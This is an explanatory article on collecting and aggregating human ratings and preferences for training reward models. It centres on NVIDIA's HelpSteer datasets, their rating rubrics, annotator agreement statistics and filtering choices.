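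Preferences can't be turned back into ratings, because many different ratings lead to the same preference. Suppose one pair of responses deserves ratings of 4 and 3, and another deserves 1 and 0. An annotator could reasonably mark the first response in each pair as "slightly better". The two labels would be identical, even though both responses are good in one pair and bad in the other. Asking more people to compare the same pairs would not reveal the difference.

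Pairwise comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, even when they link every item, as votes on LMArena link the models. LMArena therefore fixes the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 and calculates the others relative to it. A preference dataset has a separate prompt offset for every prompt, so setting them all would require people to rate at least one response to each prompt.

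A developer who wants human ratings usually has to collect new ones, because the millions of existing comparisons don't provide any. Each new set of ratings also provides preferences, so preference data remains more plentiful.

### Teaching annotators a common scale

Raters also need to agree on what each number means. Before joining the HelpSteer project, candidates passed an English assessment and took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. During HelpSteer2, the team still had to settle questions with Scale AI, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

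Comparisons avoid part of this work unless they include a preference strength. The unfiltered preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference scored 0.489 on a measure of inter-annotator agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings scored 0.465 in the initial collection, before the team clarified its guidelines. The figures may come from different stages of the project, but they suggest that preferences with strengths also need checking.

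### Does a rating cost more than a comparison?

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues argued that ratings are the more scalable format. Rating $n$ responses to a prompt takes $n$ judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$:

| Responses per prompt | Ratings needed | Comparisons of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 |

HelpSteer had four responses per prompt, so rating each response took fewer judgments than comparing every pair. HelpSteer2 reduced the number of responses to two to lessen the mental load on annotators, and with two responses, comparison takes fewer judgments.

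The argument also assumes that annotators compare every pair, which is rarely necessary. When an annotator picks the best of four responses, the choice shows that they prefer it to each of the other three, but not how they would rank those three. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs in this way.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the problem with 100 items, which form 4,950 pairs. When they compared every pair, the estimated scores correlated at about 0.96 with the true values. Their best method worked in rounds and chose the pairs whose outcomes were hardest to predict. In one experiment, about 550 comparisons chosen this way gave better results than comparing every pair. In their second experiment, the method averaged under 2,500 comparisons,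 so it is unclear exactly how many comparisons it saves. Rating each item once would take only 100 judgments, but errors in single ratings might make the scores less accurate.

Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to collect both ratings and comparisons. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. The model judged each pair in both orders, so the comparisons took 93,000 judgments at 0.65 cents each, almost the same price as a rating. Comparisons cost four times as much in total because five responses need five ratings but form ten pairs, which took 20 judgments.

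These prices are a poor guide to the cost of human labour, because developers pay for a language model by the length of the text. Workers in experiments by Shah and colleagues took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long on the rating version of a task as on the comparison version, roughly the increase expected from making two ratings instead of one comparison.

Comparisons are also expensive when developers pay for them. LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, or at most about $8 for each of more than a million comparisons. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues reported hourly pay of $28 to $90, depending on the annotator's country and education.

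### Which choices made HelpSteer2 expensive

The number of labels shows how the choices in HelpSteer2 add up. Each row of this table after the first adds one requirement to the row above it:

| Method | Labels per pair of responses |
|---|---|
| One person compares the responses | 1 |
| One person gives each response an overall rating | 2 |
| The person rates five attributes | 10 |
| An average of 3.41 people rate each response | 34 |
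| The count includes discarded annotations | About 60 |

Rating two responses takes two labels, while comparing them takes one. This disadvantage disappears when there are three or more responses per prompt and annotators would otherwise compare every pair. Rating five attributes multiplies the number of labels by five. Keeping three annotators' ratings after discarding half of those collected multiplies it by another six, but with the same quality control, a comparison dataset would also need about six verdicts per pair.

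Comparisons can also cover several attributes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference, for a total of 16 judgments per pair. HelpSteer used one annotator per response and collected ten scores for every two responses, before any discards.

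Most of HelpSteer2's labelling work therefore came from its five attributes and its quality control. Collecting ratings instead of preferences adds only a second judgment per pair and the training that gives annotators a common scale. Neither explains why ratings are so much scarcer than preferences. Two other facts explain more of the gap: people cast preference votes for free, and ratings can be converted into preferences but not the reverse.

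### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's next large preference dataset used comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 compared pairs, more than four times as many as in HelpSteer2-Preference. The dataset has four parts:

- General: 18,638 pairs.
- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM): 4,918 pairs.
- Code: 8,857 pairs in 14 programming languages.
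- Multilingual: 8,063 pairs in 13 natural languages.

The team gave two main reasons for the new collection. Existing preference datasets were mostly general chat, while people had begun to use language models for harder tasks such as debugging long programs, and nearly all of the datasets were in English only. HelpSteer2 had excluded code and other languages because its annotators lacked the expertise. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues add that experts in other domains are hard to recruit and that they wanted annotators from many regions to reflect global preferences, but none of these reasons concerns the cost of ratings.

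The project needed even more annotators than HelpSteer2. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the relevant language. Annotators also wrote one or two sentences to justify each choice. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

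Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three parts, and Translated managed those for the multilingual part. Scale AI's annotators most often chose a clear preference, while Translated's verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and produced smaller differences between responses. If training is the cause, "better" and "slightly better" mean different things in different parts of the dataset.

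More data did not always produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and tested them on RM-Bench, which checks whether reward models notice small errors and ignore differences in style. A model trained on all four parts of the extra data scored 78.5%, only slightly above the 77.3% of a model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. The multilingual part alone, which is smaller than HelpSteer2-Preference, produced the best score, 82.4%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, a model trained on the other three parts scored highest, at 73.7%.

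## How a multi-attribute rating rubric is written: the HelpSteer2 guidelines

Wang and colleagues published HelpSteer2's rating instructions and a few of the scored examples that annotators studied. Most of the definitions come from the 2023 HelpSteer guidelines. HelpSteer2 adds rules for skipping unsuitable tasks, a safety check, a confidence rating and checkboxes for specific faults.

### Tasks to skip

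An annotator receives a prompt with two responses and first decides whether to rate them at all. The guidelines list four kinds of task to flag and leave unrated:

- Tasks that contain personal information, such as names, addresses or phone numbers. A request to impersonate a famous or imaginary person is usually acceptable.
- Tasks that require fluency in another language. "Can you speak French?" is acceptable because a model can answer it mostly in English.
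- Tasks that require annotators to understand or write non-trivial code. General computing questions, such as how Python differs from C++, are acceptable.
- Tasks about the responding assistant itself, such as which licence covers its outputs. A question about who made ChatGPT is acceptable because the answer is public knowledge.

The team had already used automatic tools to remove prompts in other languages and prompts containing code, so two of these flags are for prompts the tools missed.

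Some of the remaining tasks need special rules. In a conversation, annotators rate only the final response but take the earlier turns into account, even if those turns make no sense. They may assume that the conversation will continue, so the best response is sometimes a clarifying question. If a task needs internet access that the model lacks, a response that declines for this reason should score higher than one that makes up facts.

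### The rating form

Annotators then score each response on five attributes, using a Likert-5 scale for each. Two of the attributes also have checkboxes.

| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless to the user | Fully in the spirit of the request | None |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate and complete | Incorrect information; irrelevant information; key information missing; false premise |
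| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | Repetition; change of style; contradiction |
| Complexity | Clear to anyone who knows the language | Written as if by an expert | None |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Very long or detailed for the request | None |

The checkboxes record why a response lost points. Two responses might both earn a 2 for correctness, one because it makes a false claim and the other because it is only half finished. The guidelines define the false-premise box in two ways. Annotators tick it when a response fails to address a mistake in the prompt, according to the summary of the attributes, but whenever the prompt contains such a mistake, according to the detailed instructions. Under the second definition, an annotator could tick the box even for a response that corrects the user.

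Annotators also state whether they are very confident, somewhat confident or not confident in their correctness rating. "Not confident" is for responses whose key information they could not verify.

The last item is a pass/fail safety check. A response fails if it contains hate speech, harassment, violence, sexually explicit material, encouragement of illegal acts, stereotypes or any curse word. Wang and colleagues report that the HelpSteer2 team excluded unsafe content, so the check filters responses and does not add a sixth score for the reward model.

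In the original HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues chose correctness and coherence because they considered both essential for users to trust a response to any task. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that people often prefer longer responses. Scoring verbosity separately was also meant to stop models from mistaking length for quality. They thought Open Assistant's creativity and humor attributes were too narrow, since these can improve a story but do nothing for a text-classification task.

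### How the correctness levels work

Each level has a written description. For correctness, the descriptions amount to the following:

| Score | Facts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Completely done |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, with small omissions but nothing false or misleading | Mostly done |
| 2 | A mix of right and wrong, perhaps with minor invented details | Attempted with moderate success |
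| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | Attempted with little success |
| 0 | All wrong or irrelevant | Not attempted, or the wrong task attempted |

The most important boundary is between 3 and 2. A response with a small omission can still earn a 3, but under a strict reading, one with a single invented detail can earn at most a 2. The boundary between 2 and 1 depends on how much of the response is right and how much is wrong, which is harder for two people to agree on.

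The criteria for factual accuracy and task completion can also point to different scores. Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a scientist's life, and the response is a complete poem with one wrong date. Completing the task suggests a 4, but the wrong date suggests a 2. The guidelines do not specify which criterion takes priority.

The helpfulness levels are less specific. They range from "not useful or helpful at all" through partially and mostly helpful to extremely helpful. The rating depends on how well the response matches what the user wanted, so an annotator has to infer the user's purpose before choosing a number.

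### Why a higher score is not always better

For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, a higher score means a better response. Complexity and verbosity scores describe the response, and a higher score isn't necessarily better. A 4 for complexity means the response reads as if a lawyer, scientist or other specialist wrote it, which may suit a reader in that field but not a child. A 4 for verbosity may describe a response full of useful detail or one that keeps repeating itself. A wrong answer can get a 0 for verbosity if it is short and to the point.

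Annotators judge verbosity against the length the user would expect, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long as HelpSteer's on average, but the average verbosity score rose only from 1.53 to 2.00. The prompts also changed, so comparing the two datasets does not show exactly how much length affects the score.

A rubric writer can easily turn a descriptive scale into an evaluative one by accident. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a study in which crowd workers compared responses to HelpSteer2 prompts for helpfulness and verbosity. The study's instructions define verbosity as how appropriate the length and detail are, so a rambling answer should score low, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators would score it high. A developer who combined the two kinds of label would be mixing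 opposite judgments of the same answer.

### A yes/no question

One of the published examples begins with a short paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental. The prompt then asks whether the paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The guidelines score two responses:

| Attribute | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
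| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |
| Safety | Pass | Pass |

The published example includes no reasons for its scores, but the level descriptions explain them. Both responses are true and clear, so they get full marks for correctness and coherence. The user asked for a yes or a no, and the full sentence gives the right information in a different form, which fits the description of a mostly helpful response with some room for improvement. The sentence also takes slightly more reading ability than a single word, so it scores one point higher on complexity.

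The sentence has only eight words, but it scores 2 for verbosity, or average length, because one word would have been enough. In the 2023 example about blue light, the incomplete summary has 15 words but scores only 1 for verbosity, because the user asked for two sentences.

Adding up the five scores would rank the less helpful response first, with 14 points for the sentence and 12 for "No". To get a single reward, a developer must decide how much each attribute counts and whether more verbosity should raise or lower the total.

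Another example shows that a response can be clear and still be wrong. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one response blames the condition on a tainted body and soul. The guidelines give it 0 for correctness, 3 for coherence and a fail for safety.

### The guidelines for comparing responses

For the comparisons, annotators used separate guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with HelpSteer2-Preference. These list four criteria in order of priority:

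1. Instruction following. Annotators consider every request in the prompt but give the most weight to the main one. If a user asks for a five-day surfing trip in Portugal, the response should be an itinerary of the right length, in the right country and with plenty of surfing. Any format that the user requests also counts as an instruction.
2. Correctness. Annotators search the internet when they are unsure of a fact. They prefer a response that challenges a false premise and, when a question has no definite answer, one that expresses uncertainty.
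3. Formatting that the user did not request, such as splitting an itinerary by day.
4. Clarity. Unnecessary length and irrelevant information count against a response.

The rating rubric does not rank faults by importance because annotators score each response separately. Suppose a user asks for a table of the planets' distances from the sun. One response is a table with a wrong figure, and the other gives the right figures in a paragraph. An annotator comparing the two must decide which fault is worse, but an annotator rating them can take a point off each for a different reason. Helpfulness is the only score that has to account for both kinds of fault, and the guidelines let the annotator decide how to weigh them.

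The order of priorities favors the table because using that format follows an instruction, but a separate rule favors the paragraph by defining a correct answer as "much better" than an incorrect one. The guidelines settle many trade-offs between criteria but do not resolve this conflict.

The annotator also chooses a preference strength. In the later guidelines for HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues linked each strength to the gap between the two helpfulness ratings:

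| Strength | HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines | Helpfulness gap in HelpSteer3 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Equal in instruction following and correctness, with minor differences in clarity, formatting or taste | 0 or 1 |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate | 1 or 2 |
| Much better | One response is correct, or follows all the instructions, and the other does not | 2 or more |

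The HelpSteer3 rule makes preference strengths more consistent, but it also makes preferences less independent of ratings, so any close match between the two will partly result from the instructions. The published guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference have no such rule, so they did not directly produce the 0.90 correlation between rating gaps and preferences in that dataset.

Annotators cannot choose a tie, so under the guidelines they should slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem equal in every respect. This builds a small bias towards brevity into the preferences. The ratings don't need this rule because two responses can receive the same scores.

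Comparisons need a separate option for pairs in which both responses are bad. In one example, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The responses say 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time, so the annotator should mark neither response as valid. A rating rubric needs no such option because both responses can receive a low score for correctness.

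The strength of the preference between the two answers to the yes/no question can depend on how the annotator interprets the instruction. If an annotator thinks the full sentence breaks the instruction to answer yes or no, they must rate "No" as at least "better", not "slightly better". If they think both responses follow the instruction, "No" is slightly better because it is shorter.

### Whether the attributes measure different things

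Five scores are worth collecting only if they provide more information than one. The table shows each attribute's average score and its correlation with helpfulness, as reported by Wang and colleagues. A correlation of 1 would mean the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

| Attribute | HelpSteer average | HelpSteer2 average | HelpSteer correlation | HelpSteer2 correlation |
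|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so correctness alone accounts for $0.943^2 \approx 89\%$ of the variance in helpfulness. Combined with the averages and standard deviations, this correlation gives a mean squared difference of about 0.19 between the two scores. If the labels are whole numbers, each response with different scores adds at least 1 to the sum of squared differences, so the scores can differ for at most about 19% of responses.

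Even in the original HelpSteer dataset, the other attributes added little to correctness in predicting helpfulness. Using linear regression, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness ratings. Correctness alone explains $0.8525^2 \approx 72.7\%$, so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. They may still be useful for other purposes, such as controlling response length, and these figures don't measure their effect on the reward.

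Verbosity is nearly uncorrelated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but length may still matter, because a correlation can miss a relationship that changes direction. If responses with verbosity scores of 0, 2 and 4 had helpfulness scores of 2, 4 and 2, the correlation would be zero even though verbosity completely determined helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the model classified 23.6% of them as discussing verbosity. Keyword counts for the same dataset vary too much to be a useful check on that figure. The HelpSteer2-Preference paper reports 4.0%, and the HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports 46.5%.

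### Halo and ceiling effects

Correctness and helpfulness may be so closely related because their definitions overlap. The correctness levels cover whether the response did the task, which is also most of what makes it helpful. Another reason, Wang and colleagues suggest, is that when nearly all responses are coherent, factual errors account for more of the difference between helpful and unhelpful responses.

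A halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for specific qualities, could also raise the correlation. An annotator who likes a response may check its facts less carefully and give it a high correctness score. HelpSteer2's guidelines list helpfulness first, so annotators who fill in the form in order judge the response overall before they consider particular faults.

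Ratings of different attributes can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good responses may really be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essays, for which human raters' scores on different traits had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. The study also calculated a residual halo, which is meant to exclude correlation due to the quality of the essays themselves. For the same human raters, this was 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to human scores only, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to human and AI scores together. Because the estimates depend so much on the method, the size of any halo effect in HelpSteer2 would be hard to work out from its ratings alone.

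An experiment can provide stronger evidence by changing something that should not affect the score. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models judged business models after reading that the supporter was a famous investor, a famous entrepreneur or an unknown person. The famous names shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points. The raters were AI models, so the size of the effect may not apply to people, but the method would. One could test the HelpSteer2 rubric by adding a factual error to a clearly written response and checking whether annotators also lower its coherence score.

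The low correlations for complexity and verbosity show that annotators did not repeat one number for every attribute. But this is weak evidence against a halo effect, because neither end of either scale is better, so a favorable impression of a response has no clear direction in which to shift the score.

Coherence has a different problem, a ceiling effect. The scale cannot separate responses that are all good enough for the top score. The average is 3.64 out of 4, so if the scores are whole numbers, at least 64% of responses must have the maximum. This lack of variation also tends to weaken the correlation with helpfulness, which fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2 as the responses became more coherent.

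Comparisons may still pick up some of these differences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the language model classified 30.3% of the written reasons as discussing coherence, even though most responses were rated at or near the top of the scale.

### Design rules from the HelpSteer3 revision

HelpSteer3's guidelines keep the same five attributes, now numbered from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues changed several other parts of the rubric, and the changes suggest rules for anyone writing a new one:

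- Ask for the overall score last. HelpSteer3 moved helpfulness from the beginning of the list to the end and defined it as a summary of the other ratings and anything else that matters. Annotators must also justify it in two to ten sentences without mentioning the other response. This may reduce the halo effect by directing attention to specific faults first, but a summary score will still correlate with its parts.
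- Give each fault one place. HelpSteer2 treats irrelevant information as a correctness fault and redundant information as a coherence fault. HelpSteer3 puts both under coherence. It also keeps verbosity out of most preferences, so that padding lowers the coherence score and missing information lowers the correctness score.
- Use one criterion for the whole scale. In HelpSteer2, the lower levels of complexity describe who could understand the response, while the highest describes who could have written it. A scientist can write a simple explanation, so the two criteria can disagree. HelpSteer3 asks only who could understand the response.
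- Explain how much a fault matters. HelpSteer3 gives the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets only the winner wrong, because the impact of the errors matters more than their number. For a prompt in Chinese, the suggested coherence penalty is two points for a response in English and four for one in Japanese.
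- Cover every quality that matters to users. HelpSteer2's rating rubric has no attribute or checkbox for formatting, although the preference guidelines rank it third. HelpSteer3 added a checkbox for awkward phrasing or formatting under coherence.

HelpSteer3 accepts code and other languages but has a longer list of tasks to skip. Annotators flag prompts that need information from after July 2024, responses longer than 2,000 words, or abilities the models lack, such as opening a web page. They also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, copyrighted text and unsafe content. These exclusions keep annotators from rating responses they cannot judge fairly, but leave the reward model with no human ratings for those kinds of prompts.

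## How several annotators' ratings become one label

Even with a detailed rubric, annotators often give the same response different scores. A regression reward model needs one target number per attribute, so HelpSteer2 had to combine three to five scores and handle cases where they were far apart.

### From five scores to one

Wang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Three annotators rate the response on all five attributes.
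2. If any two of the three helpfulness scores differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators rate the response.
3. The team keeps the three annotations that agree most and discards the rest.
4. If the remaining helpfulness scores for either response to the prompt still differ by more than 2 points, the team drops both responses.
5. For every other response, the label for each attribute is the average of the three scores.

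Suppose the first three annotators give a response 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness. Because these scores differ by as much as 3 points, two more people rate the response, and they give it 3 and 1. The label is the average of the three closest scores (3, 4 and 4), which is 3.67. This leaves out the scores of the two people who thought the response was nearly useless. The average of all five scores would be 2.6.

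Another response might have only four usable scores: 0, 0, 4 and 4. Any three of them include both a 0 and a 4, so the team drops the response. Averaging the four would give a 2, which no annotator chose.

If the team keeps the three closest helpfulness scores, a response with five scores always passes step 4. On a scale from 0 to 4, at least three of any five scores lie between 0 and 2, or at least three lie between 2 and 4, so the three closest differ by at most 2 points. The team dropped a tenth of the data, so that data must have had fewer than five usable scores, or the team must have judged agreement on more than one response's helpfulness.

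Most responses received fewer than five scores. If every response had either three or five annotators, the average of 3.41 means about a fifth needed the extra two.

### Quadratic-weighted kappa

To measure inter-annotator agreement, Wang and colleagues used quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. It compares the disagreement between two annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa \;=\; 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

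Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses to which the first annotator gave score $i$ and the second gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if each annotator gave each score as often as they do now but ignored the response. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The formula squares the gap between the two scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

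For example, two annotators might rate five responses like this:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Second annotator | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The squared gaps are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.6. Pairing each of the first annotator's scores with each of the second's gives 25 combinations, with an average squared gap of 3.64. Kappa is therefore $1 - 0.6/3.64 \approx 0.84$. If the second annotator gave the last response a 4 instead of a 0, the two averages would become 2.2 and 2.36, and kappa would fall to 0.07, even though the annotators would still agree exactly on two of the five responses.

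The table gives the kappa for each attribute at three stages. "After improvements" covers clearer guidelines, selecting the three closest annotations, and Scale AI's quality checks. "Final" also reflects removing responses whose helpfulness scores were still too far apart.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | Final | Typical gap between two annotators, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
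| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.89 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.88 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.86 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the root-mean-square gap between two annotators' scores, calculated from the final kappas and the published standard deviations of the labels. If a label is the average of three scores and has variance $V$, the average squared gap is about $6V(1-\kappa)/(1+2\kappa)$, and the column gives its square root.

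By this estimate, annotators differ by a little under one point on every attribute. Coherence has a much lower kappa than helpfulness because most coherence scores are near the top of the scale, so a one-point gap is large compared with the real differences between responses. A reward model therefore has less to learn from the coherence scores, even though annotators were no more careless when they rated coherence.

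Kappa describes the agreement between single annotators, and an average of three scores is more reliable than one. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, $3\kappa/(1+2\kappa)$, the initial helpfulness kappa of 0.465 would give the average a reliability of about 0.72 without any filtering.

### The same steps for preferences

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues again kept the three most similar annotations for each pair. They averaged these preferences, which run from −3 to 3 with no zero, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They then applied two filters:

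- They removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest preferences were more than 2 points apart. In their example, the preferences are −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is removed.
- They removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. Preferences of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so this pair is removed too, although two of the three annotators preferred the first response.

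This left 7,118 pairs. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

After both filters, the remaining annotators always agree on which response is better. If their preferences span no more than 2 points, they can be on opposite sides only when they chose −1 and 1, and any such mixture of three preferences averages to zero after rounding, so the second filter removes it. The final kappa of 0.878, measured on this filtered data, is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings partly because that filter removed the closest comparisons, and the ratings had no such filter.

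The raw figures, 0.465 for helpfulness ratings and 0.489 for preferences, are a fairer comparison and suggest that the two were about equally noisy.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and subtracted each annotator's helpfulness score for one response from their score for the other. The kappa for these differences was 0.389. Annotators may therefore agree somewhat more when they compare responses directly than when their preferences are inferred from their scores. But direct comparisons and score differences use different scales, and only the score differences allow ties.

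### What label quality does to the reward model

Wang and colleagues used the same settings to train Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and on HelpSteer2. The table breaks down the two reward models' RewardBench scores by section:

| RewardBench section | Trained on HelpSteer | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| Chat hard | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 56.8 | 92.8 |
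| Reasoning | 54.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 66.1 | 88.8 |

The HelpSteer model was close to guessing on three of the four sections, even though HelpSteer has far more rated responses. However, the datasets differ in several ways besides the number of annotators:

- Scale AI wrote about half of HelpSteer's prompts, and templates produced the rest. Many include a long reference text, and all are single-turn. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and about 29% have several turns.
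- A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all of HelpSteer's responses. HelpSteer2's come from three generations of NVIDIA models, Mixtral and human writers.
- HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.98, so the reward model sees clearer contrasts between good and bad responses.
- HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently, while HelpSteer2's rated both responses to a prompt in sequence, which was meant to make their scores more consistent.

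A model trained on HH-RLHF, which also has one label per item, scored 73.9 with the same settings, so having one annotator doesn't by itself explain the low score.

The preference data provide a cleaner test, because Wang and colleagues changed only the filters. With both the three-annotation rule and the spread limit, their reward model scored 93.7. Putting back the pairs with a spread of more than 2 lowered the score to 92.7, and using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. The score on the chat-hard section, which has the subtlest comparisons, fell from 85.7 to 84.2 and then to 82.2.

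This model started from a regression reward model that already scored 93.0, so further training on the less filtered preferences made it slightly worse, while training on the filtered preferences improved it.

Differences this small call for some caution, because in a separate check the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3 when the team removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench. The drop from 92.7 to 92.3 is the same size, so the evidence for keeping only three annotations is weaker than the evidence for the spread limit.

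### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Keeping the most similar scores raises measured agreement even when the scores contain no information. Suppose five annotators flip coins to choose between "good" and "bad". At least three of the flips always match, so the three most similar labels agree perfectly, and across many responses their kappa is 1. The rise in agreement on preferences from 0.489 to 0.843 came entirely from choosing which annotations and pairs to count. Selection and clearer guidelines both contributed to the rise for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

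Filtering may also remove real differences of taste. Zhang and colleagues, who include three of HelpSteer2's creators, examined the ratings from before the filtering. In 24% of pairs, annotators favored different responses and at least one annotator's preference was more than slight. In 15% of pairs, each response had at least one annotator who rated it 2 or more points above the other.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from HelpSteer2 and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

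| Likely cause of disagreement | Share of diverging pairs |
|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 44% |
| Formatting | 32% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 24% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% |
| Refusals | 8% |

One ambiguous prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences, so treating them as noise is a mistake. However, they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and did not ask the annotators.

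HelpSteer2 partly addresses this objection by allowing annotators' ratings to differ by up to 2 points, half the scale, because some differences are subjective. About four-fifths of responses had only three ratings to begin with, so no one chose which to keep.

Some of the disagreement also looks like error. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the unfiltered ratings, scores for the same response differed by at least 2 points in 43.5% of cases for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness. If taste caused most of the disagreement, annotators should agree much more about correctness than about helpfulness. But the two attributes are so closely related in HelpSteer2 that a dispute over taste may have affected both scores.

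RewardBench cannot settle the matter because its questions each have one accepted winner, and a reward model that has learned the majority's preferences loses no accuracy on such questions by ignoring everyone else's. The filtering results show that dissenting labels make a single score less accurate on these questions, but those labels may still be useful for something else.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

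Developers can keep conflicting labels if the reward model predicts a range of opinions instead of one score. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct training target. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes models that also learn a numerical profile of each annotator. These models can handle thousands of annotators who each label only a few items, much like HelpSteer2's workforce.

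Zhang and colleagues tested reward models built from Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2. An ordinary regression reward model scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.22 points apart when they diverged, so it still clearly favored one response. Their alternative is a classifier that predicts the share of annotators who will choose each of the five scores. They identify divisive responses by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest scores.

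The team measured how often each model ranks a randomly chosen pair of responses on which annotators disagree as more divisive than one on which they agree. Guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary regression model trained on combined labels scored 0.488. The classifier scored 0.648, which is better than chance but still misses much of the disagreement. The classifier was slightly less accurate than the regression model at picking the response that annotators preferred, at 65.9% against 66.9%.

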